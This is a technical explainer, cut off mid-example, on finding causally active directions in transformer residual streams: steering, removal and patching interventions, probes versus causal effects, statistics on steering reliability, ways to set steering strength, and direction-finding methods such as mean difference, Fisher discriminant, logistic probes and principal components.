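# Finding causally active subspaces in transformer residual streams and testing whether they generalise across models

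## Residual streams, directions and interventions

A causally active subspace is a small part of a language model's internal state whose alteration changes a stated output, on average over a stated set of inputs. Researchers in interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, look for such subspaces because they offer a way to control a model's behaviour. Whether a model refuses a request or labels a statement true may depend on a few numbers among the thousands in its state. The search needs care because many alterations do almost nothing, a search method can return a direction that only looks important, and a result from one model may not hold in another.

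### The residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, or blocks, and each block has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. For block $\ell$, Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, write the update as

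$$u^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad h^{(\ell)} = u^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(u^{(\ell)}).$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at one token position after block $\ell$. Unrolling the formula gives $h^{(\ell)}$ as the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far, and this running sum is the residual stream. The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that real models apply along the way.

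*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) made the name "residual stream" standard in interpretability. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output through another, and whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. So if an experimenter changes the vector at one point, every later layer computes from the changed vector. The site of an intervention is the layer and token position, or positions, where the experimenter makes the change.

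The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, it has 4,096.

### Directions, subspaces and projections

A direction is a unit vector $v$ in the residual stream's space. The dot product $v^\top h$ is the coordinate of the state $h$ along $v$, and the projection of $h$ onto $v$ is $(v^\top h)\,v$. A subspace consists of all linear combinations of one or more directions, and its rank is the number of linearly independent directions among them. If the columns of a matrix $P$ are orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of $h$ onto the subspace is $PP^\top h$, which reduces to $(v^\top h)\,v$ when $v$ is the only column.

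Researchers study directions in the residual stream rather than individual entries of the vector because the entries have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but different numbers in every entry. For the same reason, entry 17 in one model has nothing to do with entry 17 in another. The rotation preserves the geometry of the stream, including how the subspace a layer adds to lines up with the subspaces later layers take their input from. An attention head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can easily use subspaces that do not overlap.

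### Logits and log odds

After the last block, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which is the dot product of the final state with that token's vector. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) writes the probability of word $y$ after text $x$ as proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the final state and $\gamma(y)$ is the word's vector.

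Many experiments come down to two candidate answers, such as Yes and No. The log odds between them are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = \text{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{No}),$$

because the softmax's normalising factor cancels. At zero the two answers are equally likely, and each added unit multiplies the odds of Yes by about 2.7. Log odds make a convenient output measure: they keep moving when a probability is already stuck near 0 or 1, and at the last layer they are a linear function of the state.

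### Four interventions, with numbers

Steering adds a scaled direction to the state:

$$h' = h + a\,v.$$

Removal subtracts the state's projection on the direction, so that its coordinate there becomes zero:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v.$$

Subspace patching needs two inputs. The experimenter runs the model on a source input, records the state at the site, then runs it on a base input and swaps in only the part of the source state that lies in the subspace:

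$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + PP^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

Whole-state patching swaps in everything, $h' = h_{\text{source}}$.

In a toy model, the residual stream has two entries, and the computation after the site sets the log odds of Yes equal to the second entry. The base input gives the state $(3, -1)$, so the log odds are $-1$ and No is more likely than Yes. The source input gives $(1, 3)$. The base state's coordinate along the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 1$, and the source state's is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3$.

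| Intervention on the base run | Calculation | New state | Log odds | Chance of Yes over No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (3, −1) | −1 | 27% |
| Steering with a = 3 | (3, −1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) | (4.8, 1.4) | 1.4 | 80% |
| Removal | (3, −1) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) | (2.4, −1.8) | −1.8 | 14% |
| Subspace patching, rank 1 | (3, −1) + (3 − 1) × (0.6, 0.8) | (4.2, 0.6) | 0.6 | 65% |
| Whole-state patching | replace everything | (1, 3) | 3 | 95% |

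Patching the one direction moves the log odds by 1.6, compared with 4 for the whole state, so whole-state patching is a useful baseline. In a real network, more layers lie between the patched site and the output, and they are nonlinear, so measuring the effect requires running the rest of the model instead of taking a dot product.

The four operations also use different properties of a vector. Steering shifts the state by the same amount for every input, while the shift from removal or patching depends on the existing state. The vector's length affects steering but not removal. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point to a well-known study of refusal that used one vector for both, at full length for steering and scaled to unit length for removal. The study reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Both interventions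 worked, but they tested slightly different claims.

### Reading is not changing

A probe is a linear function, $w^\top h + b$, fitted to predict a property of the input from the state $h$. Fitting it requires only recorded states and labels, not the model's output, so probes are limited as evidence about what a model does.

In the toy model, a probe can succeed on an entry that doesn't affect the output. Suppose the first entry is always near 1 for inputs whose correct answer is Yes and near 3 for inputs whose correct answer is No. A probe on that entry then classifies perfectly, but patching the entry from source to base changes the state to $(1, -1)$ and leaves the log odds at $-1$.

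In real networks, a probe can be accurate without finding a direction that the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, notes that a probe can pick up something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech, that later layers may never use what the probe reads, and that a flexible enough probe can fit noise. Many probes can also reach the same accuracy with different directions, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses, so accuracy alone cannot identify which direction the model uses, if it uses any of them.

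In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) measured the gap in Llama-2-7B, using prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They fitted birth-year probes to the state after layer 8 at the end of the name, then patched one direction at a time from one person's run into another's. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should move to the source person's decade, and the intervention loss (the mean squared error) should fall.

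| Direction | Error when reading the birth year | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | | 13.7 |
| Ordinary least-squares probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe (penalises large weights) | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction directly on the results of patching. Of the three methods, its direction decodes the birth year least accurately, but patching it gives the most control over the model's answer. The least-squares probe decodes the year most accurately, yet patching its direction works no better than not patching at all.

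The reason is how least squares sets the probe's weights. Along each principal direction of the states, the uncorrelated axes along which they vary, the probe's weight is the covariance with the target divided by the variance. Where the states barely vary, the divisor is tiny, so even a slight accidental covariance produces a huge weight. Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored their probes on the same 8,000 prompts, so some of the least-squares probe's accuracy must come from overfitting. But overfitting cannot fully explain the result. They also studied a small transformer for which they could list every possible input up to a fixed length, which leaves no sampling noise to fit, and the least-squares probe's plane still lay at 89.8 degrees to the one that DAS found.

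A probe's direction can include features that affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each state as a sum of a few features from a large set of learned directions. They measured the output as the log odds of True over False. Deleting features that ranked high both for the probe and for the output's sensitivity to them flipped up to 27% of answers. Deleting equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random sets flipped 1%. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the first two figures became 12.2% and 8.5%. Features that ranked high only for the probe therefore still had more effect than random ones, and part of the original gap between 27% and 6% was due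 to the choice of feature set.

Probes and steering vectors also differ in a more basic way: both are lists of $d$ numbers, but they are different kinds of object. If we change coordinates with an invertible matrix $A$, so that each state $h$ becomes $Ah$, a steering vector $v$ must become $Av$ to have the same effect, while a probe's weights $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. Yao and colleagues show that using a probe's weights as a steering vector assumes a particular geometry for the space.

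Different interventions can also give conflicting results. Ding and Zhang studied causal yes/no questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as a made-up world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, a linear probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time, while the models themselves answered only 35% to 52.5% of the questions correctly. Part of the probe's success may come from question format, which Ding and Zhang acknowledge was confounded with the label. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they then removed a direction computed from pairs of opposed questions, which reduced the difference between the model's output distributions for the two questions in a pair by 96%. Changing the coordinate along the same direction moved accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, a change they could not distinguish from zero.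 Whole-state patching on 42 questions that the model had got wrong raised accuracy from 0 to 57%. With samples this small, the failure to change accuracy along the direction is weak evidence of no effect, but the results would make sense if the direction takes part in the computation without being enough to determine the answer.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis gives a reason to expect single directions to carry information of interest. In its usual form, it is the claim that neural networks represent the features of their input as directions in the space of internal states.

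Park and colleagues separate three meanings of the claim that models represent concepts linearly. The first is that the differences between matched pairs of words, such as king and queen or man and woman, all lie along a common line. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves others alone. To connect these meanings, they prove that if the word vectors of all the pairs differ along one direction, the log odds between the two words of a pair are linear in the model's state, with that direction as the coefficient. They also prove that adding the concept's steering vector raises the odds of the target concept without changing concepts that can vary independently of it. The proofs apply to the last layer, where only the softmax remains, but most interventions are made much earlier.

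*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature networks use is a linear direction, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has counterexamples. Transformers represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and in several models the numbers in addition problems form a spiral. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, since any counterexample can be counted as one of the nonlinear features. The results also depend on how researchers define the feature. When they probed a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, accuracy was 62% to 75% for black versus white stones and 99% for "my stone" versus "your stone". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a feature is linear is only definite if it specifies the model, the place in the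 network, the feature, the data, and whether the model uses the feature or it can merely be read there.

Even the weak form justifies a search. If a concept is a direction, we can find it by estimating one vector, read it with one dot product and change it with one addition. A search can still find weekdays represented as a circle, because the circle fits in a two-dimensional subspace. The search may fail for a given concept at a given site, so each candidate must be tested by intervention.

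It is less clear whether success in one model carries over to others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that linear structure comes from the way a model learns conditional probabilities, whatever its architecture, which suggests that many models should have it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, reports a theorem that also supports this expectation: under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that assign the same probabilities to text or in none of them. But models from different developers, or of different sizes, do not assign the same probabilities, and Lee and colleagues warn that support from one model guarantees nothing about another with different training data or architecture. Experiments therefore need to determine which directions or small subspaces have a reliable average effect on one model's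 output, and how far those findings apply to models of other sizes and from other families.

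## Defining the effect and how reliable it must be

Almost any change to the residual stream slightly alters some output on some input, so calling a direction "causally active" rules out nothing by itself. The claim can be falsified only once the experimenter has specified the inputs, the output measure, the site, the intervention and its strength.

### The average effect

Let $m(x)$ be the output measure on input $x$, such as the log odds of Yes over No. Let $m_a(x)$ be the same measure when the experimenter applies the chosen intervention at the chosen site with strength $a$. The effect on one input is the difference between the two, and the average effect is its expectation over a stated distribution of inputs $D$:

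$$\Delta(x) = m_a(x) - m(x), \qquad \text{average effect} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\Delta(x)].$$

Changing any of the five choices can change the result. In the toy model above, steering along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ with strength $a$ raises the log odds by $0.8a$ on every input. Removal changes them by $-0.8c$, where $c$ is the state's coordinate along $v$. If $c$ is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, removal lowers the log odds by 0.8 on the first half and raises them by 0.8 on the second, so its average effect is zero. An experimenter who tried only removal and looked only at the mean would conclude that the direction has no effect.

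The measured effect also depends on which layer is steered. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four chat models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. The most effective layers were 35% to 52% of the way through Mistral and two Llama models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Testing all four at the same relative depth would have made at least one of them look less steerable than it is.

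Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, draws the same conclusion for social scientists who want to use models' internal states to measure the effect of, say, a respectful tone. The average effect is specific to the model that produced the states and the subspace the researcher estimated, so it isn't a universal effect of respectfulness.

### What an average can hide

Suppose direction A raises the log odds of the desired answer by 1 on every input, while direction B raises them by 3 on half of the inputs and lowers them by 1 on the other half. With 100 inputs, the results look like this:

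| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 2 |
| Share of inputs with the wrong sign | 0% | 50% |
| Approximate 95% interval for the mean | 1 to 1 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

B's mean effect is statistically reliable because its interval excludes zero, but B still pushes half of the inputs the wrong way. Collecting more inputs would narrow the interval without changing that share.

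Which direction is more useful depends on the inputs' log odds before the intervention. If they are −0.5, A flips every answer and B flips half. If they are −2, A flips none and B still flips half.

A pattern like B's can easily arise when a direction mixes two effects. In a multiple-choice test, a steering vector might add 1 to the log odds of the desired answer through its intended behaviour, and also add 2 to the log odds of whichever answer is labelled A. The total effect on the desired answer is +3 when it is labelled A and −1 when it is labelled B. Shuffling the letters balances the test, but the vector still pushes the model towards A.

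### Spread, wrong signs and a paired interval

A report should therefore give two statistics alongside the mean. The first is the spread of $\Delta(x)$, as a standard deviation or, better, a histogram, which would show B's two clusters. The second is the share of inputs with the wrong sign, which is $P(\Delta(x) < 0)$ when the intervention should raise the measure. This share is hard to interpret without the spread, because a useless direction whose tiny effects scatter around zero also has the wrong sign about half the time.

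The remaining statistic is a bootstrap interval for the mean. The experimenter draws a sample with replacement from the data, equal in size to the original, computes its mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these means. Each draw must keep an input's results with and without the intervention together and, in patching experiments, keep each base input with its source input.

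Pairing matters because log odds usually vary far more across inputs than an intervention changes them. Suppose the unmodified log odds have a standard deviation of 5 across inputs and are unrelated to the effect. For direction B, resampling pairs gives the interval in the table, 0.6 to 1.4. Resampling the two sets of results separately gives roughly −0.4 to 2.4, which includes zero even though the effect is real.

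Sometimes even a pair is too small a unit to resample. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) steered a model that judges photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings, and resampled whole earthquakes as well as individual buildings, because buildings hit by the same earthquake aren't independent. Prompts written from one template aren't independent either, so the template is the unit to resample. Intervals computed this way don't cover variation between models, which are a separate unit of sampling.

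### How reliable steering is across inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to examine this variation input by input, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, and 40 multiple-choice datasets, most about a model's personality or its attitudes to risk. For each dataset they computed the mean difference between states at matching and non-matching answers, then added it at seven multiples from −1.5 to 1.5. They defined steerability as the slope of the log odds against the multiple. In every dataset some inputs had a negative slope, and in several datasets nearly half did.

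The mixture described above was part of the cause. Although Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter, and which of Yes and No, stood for the behaviour, the vectors worked better for one letter or word than for the other. In some datasets this explained much of the variance. Reporting the effect separately for each answer format is an easy way to catch the problem.

Steerability depended more on the behaviour than on which of these two models was steered. The rank correlation between the datasets' steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.77. Changing the prompts, for instance by adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, weakened steering on average but preserved the ranking of datasets fairly well (a correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen).

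Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B, with 250 training and 500 test inputs per dataset. They mostly used a single strength, adding the mean difference once, and counted an input as reversed if the log odds of the matching answer fell. Steering reversed about a third of all inputs, and between 3% and 50% in individual datasets.

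They also looked for warning signs that a researcher could check before steering. The effect was larger and more reliable when the differences between individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes overlapped little along the steering direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same model and the same datasets, measures the overlap with the discriminability index

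$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each class's coordinates along the direction. A high $d'$ means well-separated classes. The thesis suggests that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the model's representation of the behaviour well. That fits the data, though so does a vector that has picked up a letter preference.

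Braun and colleagues also built vectors from seven styles of training prompt. All seven styles performed about equally well on average, but vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86. So a positive average effect isn't enough to identify the direction the model itself uses for that behaviour.

More recent work also finds inputs that barely respond to steering, in addition to those that respond in reverse. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful shift at standard strengths. The paper calls these prompts "anti-steerable", but Tan and colleagues use that term for reversed prompts, so this quarter is not directly comparable to Braun's third. A multiplier of 8 moved the log odds on almost every prompt, but the completions often became incoherent or went off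 topic, so increasing the strength is a poor way to make steering reliable.

Average effects, however, can be very stable. Raj selected 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength on validation data, froze them, and measured them again on new inputs. The mean gain in the probability of the intended answer was 12.5 percentage points on the validation data and 12.4 on the new inputs, and the rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. The effect could still be reversed on many inputs, since an average over a few hundred inputs can be steady while the individual effects vary widely. Stable averages on new inputs also don't imply that steering works across models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried three other steering methods on up to 36 models and saw no improvement in many of them.

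How reliable an effect must be depends on the claim. Researchers can call a subspace causally active on average if the interval for its mean effect excludes zero on inputs that were not used to choose it, and if random directions and directions from shuffled labels do clearly worse. To claim that the subspace controls a behaviour, they must also show that the effect has the wrong sign on only a small share of inputs. Direction B would meet the first standard but not the second. No study has established a standard threshold, so researchers should fix one before they see the test results.

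### Setting the strength

A raw coefficient is hard to interpret because residual streams differ enormously in scale between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports typical state lengths of about 10 in a LLaMA model, 40 in a Qwen model and 40,000 in a Gemma model. An added vector of length 10 would be as long as a typical state in the LLaMA model, a quarter as long in the Qwen model, and about 0.025% as long in the Gemma model. Researchers handle this in three ways.

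**A fraction of the residual norm.** The norm is the length of the state vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets

$$h' = h + a\,\|h\|\,v,$$

and tries values of $a$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The strength then has the same geometric meaning at every layer and in every model. It takes no account of how far states actually move when the property of interest changes.

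**A multiple of the observed class difference.** Here the unit is the length of the mean difference between inputs with the property and inputs without it:

$$h' = h + a\,\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|\,v,$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are now the mean states of the two classes. At $a = 1$, steering moves a state about as far as the property does in real data.

These two conventions can give very different strengths, as they do in Zhou's experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. The experiment extracted directions for emotions from photographs of everyday scenes. At layers 22 to 24, the average residual norms ran from about 244 to 391, and the class differences had lengths of 33 to 59. The ratio of norm to length is 7.4 at the lower ends of these ranges and 6.6 at the upper ends, so a strength of 1 on the residual scale is about seven class differences.

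One class difference was too strong an intervention for this model. When the model had to name the emotion in a picture, half a class difference of "fear" raised the share of "fear" answers from 5% to 13%. At one class difference, accuracy averaged over the four emotion categories fell from 61% to 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. At two class differences, 60% of the answers were "fear". Zhou chose half a class difference, which is about 7% of the residual norm. The grid of tenths described above would have missed this strength because its smallest nonzero step is larger.

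**A fixed side effect.** Two directions of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so a fair comparison may need to hold the disturbance constant instead. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after steering. For distributions $p$ and $q$ it is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when they are identical. *SteerCheck* (2026) averages it over a bank of neutral prompts $N$ that have nothing to do with the behaviour:

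$$\kappa(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim N}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_a(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The experimenter picks a budget $\kappa_0$ and, for each direction, searches for the strength $a$ at which $\kappa(a) = \kappa_0$. The search uses only the neutral prompts, so the experimenter can't tune the strength to make the result look better.

For small interventions the side effect grows with the square of the strength. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves this for steering vectors that change the logits linearly. To second order, and for a unit direction $v$,

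$$\kappa(a) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,a^2\,v^\top F v.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a small shift in each direction. The divergence has no term proportional to $a$ because it has its minimum, zero, at $a = 0$. Suppose $v^\top F v$ is 0.02 for one direction and 0.08 for another. At $a = 1$, their side effects are 0.01 and 0.04. If the limit on side effects is 0.01, the second direction can have a strength of at most 0.5.

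The square rule also helps when the experimenter has measured only a few strengths. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* interpolates the effect linearly in $\sqrt{\kappa}$, which is roughly proportional to strength. If two neighbouring strengths give side effects of 0.01 and 0.04 and effects of 0.8 and 1.4, the square roots of the side effects are 0.1 and 0.2. A budget of 0.0225 has a square root of 0.15, halfway between them, so the estimated effect is 1.1.

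A KL budget applies only to the neutral text, number of tokens and model on which the experimenter measured it. Next-token probabilities on neutral sentences may hardly change while long answers deteriorate badly. Raj's results suggest caution about any single check. That study limited side effects with three multiple-choice benchmarks, choosing strengths expected to lower accuracy by at most three percentage points on each. At those strengths, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not one of the three benchmarks, still fell by an average of 10 points, although most of the individual declines were within sampling error.

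The KL budget is the fairest of the three scales for comparing directions within a model, because it stops a direction from scoring higher merely by disturbing the model more. However, a direction that hardly affects neutral text gets a very large strength, which may push the model's states far outside their normal range. Reporting the same strength in units of class differences shows when this happens, and takes no extra work if the class means are already available.

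### One direction, different outputs

Even when the inputs, site and strength are fixed, the choice of output measure can determine whether a direction seems to matter. When Zhou added the fear direction to the building assessments, the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged rose from 27% to 76%. But the model got worse at telling unsafe buildings from the rest, with $d'$ falling from 1.52 to 1.03. It had mainly become more likely to answer "unsafe". These results come from a test set of only 65 buildings.

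Raj found a similar difference between multiple-choice and free-text results. A language model judge scored written answers from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. The sycophancy score moved in the direction of steering, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

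Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper than after one they have settled. In the small open model Gemma 3 4B, they computed a direction at layer 18 as the mean difference between prompts about settled and open outcomes, using 756 matched pairs. In 91% of 756 new pairs, the settled version had the higher coordinate along this direction.

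They then steered along it while the model chose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Steering had no consistent effect on the wager. The median change was zero at all five strengths, from −50 to +150. The mean rose by 7 to 15 francs at the positive strengths, but it also rose by 12 at −50, where a direction that governed risk-taking should have lowered it. When the model instead labelled the same situations as "realized" or "paper", steering shifted the labels slightly in the expected direction. The share of "realized" labels was 12.0% at −100, 14.0% without steering, and 19.8% at +100.

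Several problems weaken the contrast. The labelling test used a version of the direction computed from all the prompts, including the test prompts, and some of the labelling prompts contained the instructions twice. The wager measure is also less sensitive. Walsh and Barkett compared the model's probabilities for the two labels, but for wagers they had only the number the model wrote, which can stay the same while the underlying probabilities shift. Each wager comparison excluded about a quarter of the prompts because they lacked usable answers, and the study reports no confidence intervals.

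The strength may also have been too low. On the training pairs, the average gap between settled and open prompts along the direction was 417. If that figure refers to a unit vector, as the steering strengths do, the strongest push was about a third of the gap. A push too weak to change the written number would have no visible effect with either sign, so the lack of a reversal doesn't rule out a weak push, as Walsh and Barkett argue it does. A test that used one version of the direction, pushed by the full gap with each sign, and measured the model's probabilities for different wagers would help to show whether the direction doesn't influence betting or the experiment couldn't detect its influence.

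## Finding directions from a model's activations

An experimenter needs a direction to test before measuring any effect. The method that needs the least compute is to run the model over labelled texts, record its states at one site, and compute a direction from the states and labels alone. This takes one forward pass per text, and the same pass can supply the states for every layer. Methods of this kind never alter the model, so a separate experiment must test whether the directions they find affect its behaviour.

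### Recording the states

The experimenter collects texts with and without the property that are otherwise as alike as possible, and sets some aside for testing. The experimenter should split the texts by question or template to keep near-copies of training texts out of the test set.

Token position matters too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* averages the states over the whole prompt. Sadeghi and Becker use the last token in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, where they also tested alternatives. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. When they applied a direction fitted at the last token to every token and kept the highest score, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. Averaging the states and refitting the direction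 raised or lowered it by less than 0.02.

### The mean difference

The mean difference is the average state of one class minus the average state of the other:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

The difference between the two class means, scaled to unit length, is the direction along which the means lie farthest apart. Computing it requires only two averages, so the method works with far fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a study of a neural network in particle physics, calls this method the most common way to build a steering vector in language models.

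Its simplicity also causes its two main problems. First, the vector includes anything else that differs on average between the classes, such as the preference for one answer letter in Tan and colleagues' experiments. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* checks for this by planting an unrelated topic in the data and measuring the cosine between the steering vector and the topic's direction. Second, as *Who Moved My Z Boson?* points out, differences can cancel. If half of the matched pairs differ by +2 along some direction and the other half by −2, the mean difference along it is zero, however strongly the model responds to each pair.

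### The Fisher discriminant and the family in between

Widely separated means don't guarantee good detection, because each class may also spread widely along the same direction. The Fisher discriminant takes the spread into account by maximising

$$\frac{(w^\top \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma_W\, w}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance matrix, the average of the two classes' covariance matrices weighted by class size. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. If the spread is the same in every direction, the discriminant coincides with the mean difference, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes.

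The covariance matrix makes this method demanding. For a state with 4,096 entries it contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and with fewer examples than dimensions it has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\lambda I + \Sigma_W)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

scaled to unit length. As $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ approaches the mean difference, and as it shrinks, the covariance has more influence. Raw values of $\lambda$ are not comparable between models, so Sadeghi and Becker express them in multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. This was about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. At $\lambda = \tau$, the measured covariance and a perfectly even spread with the same total variance get equal weight.

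If the within-class covariance matrix has no inverse, then as $\lambda$ approaches zero, the result approaches the part of the mean difference that lies in directions where the training examples of each class don't vary, rather than the Fisher discriminant. Such directions exist because the sample is small.

### Logistic probes

A logistic probe models the probability of the property as

$$P(\text{property} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}.$$

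An optimiser adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the observed labels as likely as possible, usually with a penalty on the length of $w$. The experimenter tunes the strength of this penalty on validation data. The fit uses every example instead of just the class averages, so it can separate classes whose means don't locate the boundary well, as Braun notes. It also doesn't require the classes to be Gaussian.

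If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance and there is plenty of data, the probe learns the Fisher direction. With fewer examples than dimensions, many directions can separate the training classes perfectly, and the penalty determines which one the optimiser returns. As the penalty goes to zero, this direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the nearest examples of the two classes.

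Researchers often reuse probe weights for steering. *RAPTOR* (2026) does this with carefully penalised logistic probes, and sets the steering strength at each layer so that the probe's predicted probability reaches about 0.9999 or 0.0001. The probability almost always reaches its target, but this would happen with any probe, because adding $a\,w$ to the state raises $w^\top h$ by $a\|w\|^2$ regardless of how the change affects the model's output. *RAPTOR* therefore also uses a language model to judge the steered text.

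Accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between vectors. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorts medical failures of language models into three types. Probe weights classified 51.2% correctly and contrastive vectors 51.5%, compared with about 35% for a random control, but the two sets of vectors pointed in different directions.

### Principal components

The first principal component is the unit vector along which the states vary most. If $S$ is the covariance matrix of all the states together, it is

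$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} v^\top S\, v,$$

and each later component maximises the same quantity among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. The experimenter subtracts the overall mean and computes the leading eigenvectors of $S$. The method needs labels only to decide which component matters and which way it points, since $v$ and $-v$ explain the variance equally well. It also returns several directions at once, which helps when the property may need a subspace of rank two or more.

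The states may vary most with something irrelevant, such as topic or length. If the texts come in matched pairs, taking the principal components of the differences within pairs removes whatever the two texts share. Subtracting the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ first would discard the average shift between the two texts, because the second-moment matrix of the differences equals their covariance plus $\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$. Principal components of the differences can also reveal a direction along which half of the pairs differ by +2 and half by −2, which the mean difference misses because the two halves cancel.

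### Why the best detector need not be the best lever

Suppose the state has two entries, the classes are equally common and Gaussian, and

$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 2\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -2\\ -2 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The class means differ only in the first entry, so the mean difference is $(1, 0)$ after scaling. The Fisher discriminant is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = (2, -4)$, or $(0.45, -0.89)$ after scaling, which is 63 degrees from the mean difference. It gives most of its weight to the second entry, even though that entry has the same average in both classes. The two entries rise and fall together within each class, so subtracting a multiple of the second cancels much of the noise in the first.

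The last two columns of the table show how far one unit of steering moves the log odds, under two assumptions about what the later layers compute. In case 1 the log odds equal the first entry. In case 2 they equal the first entry minus twice the second.

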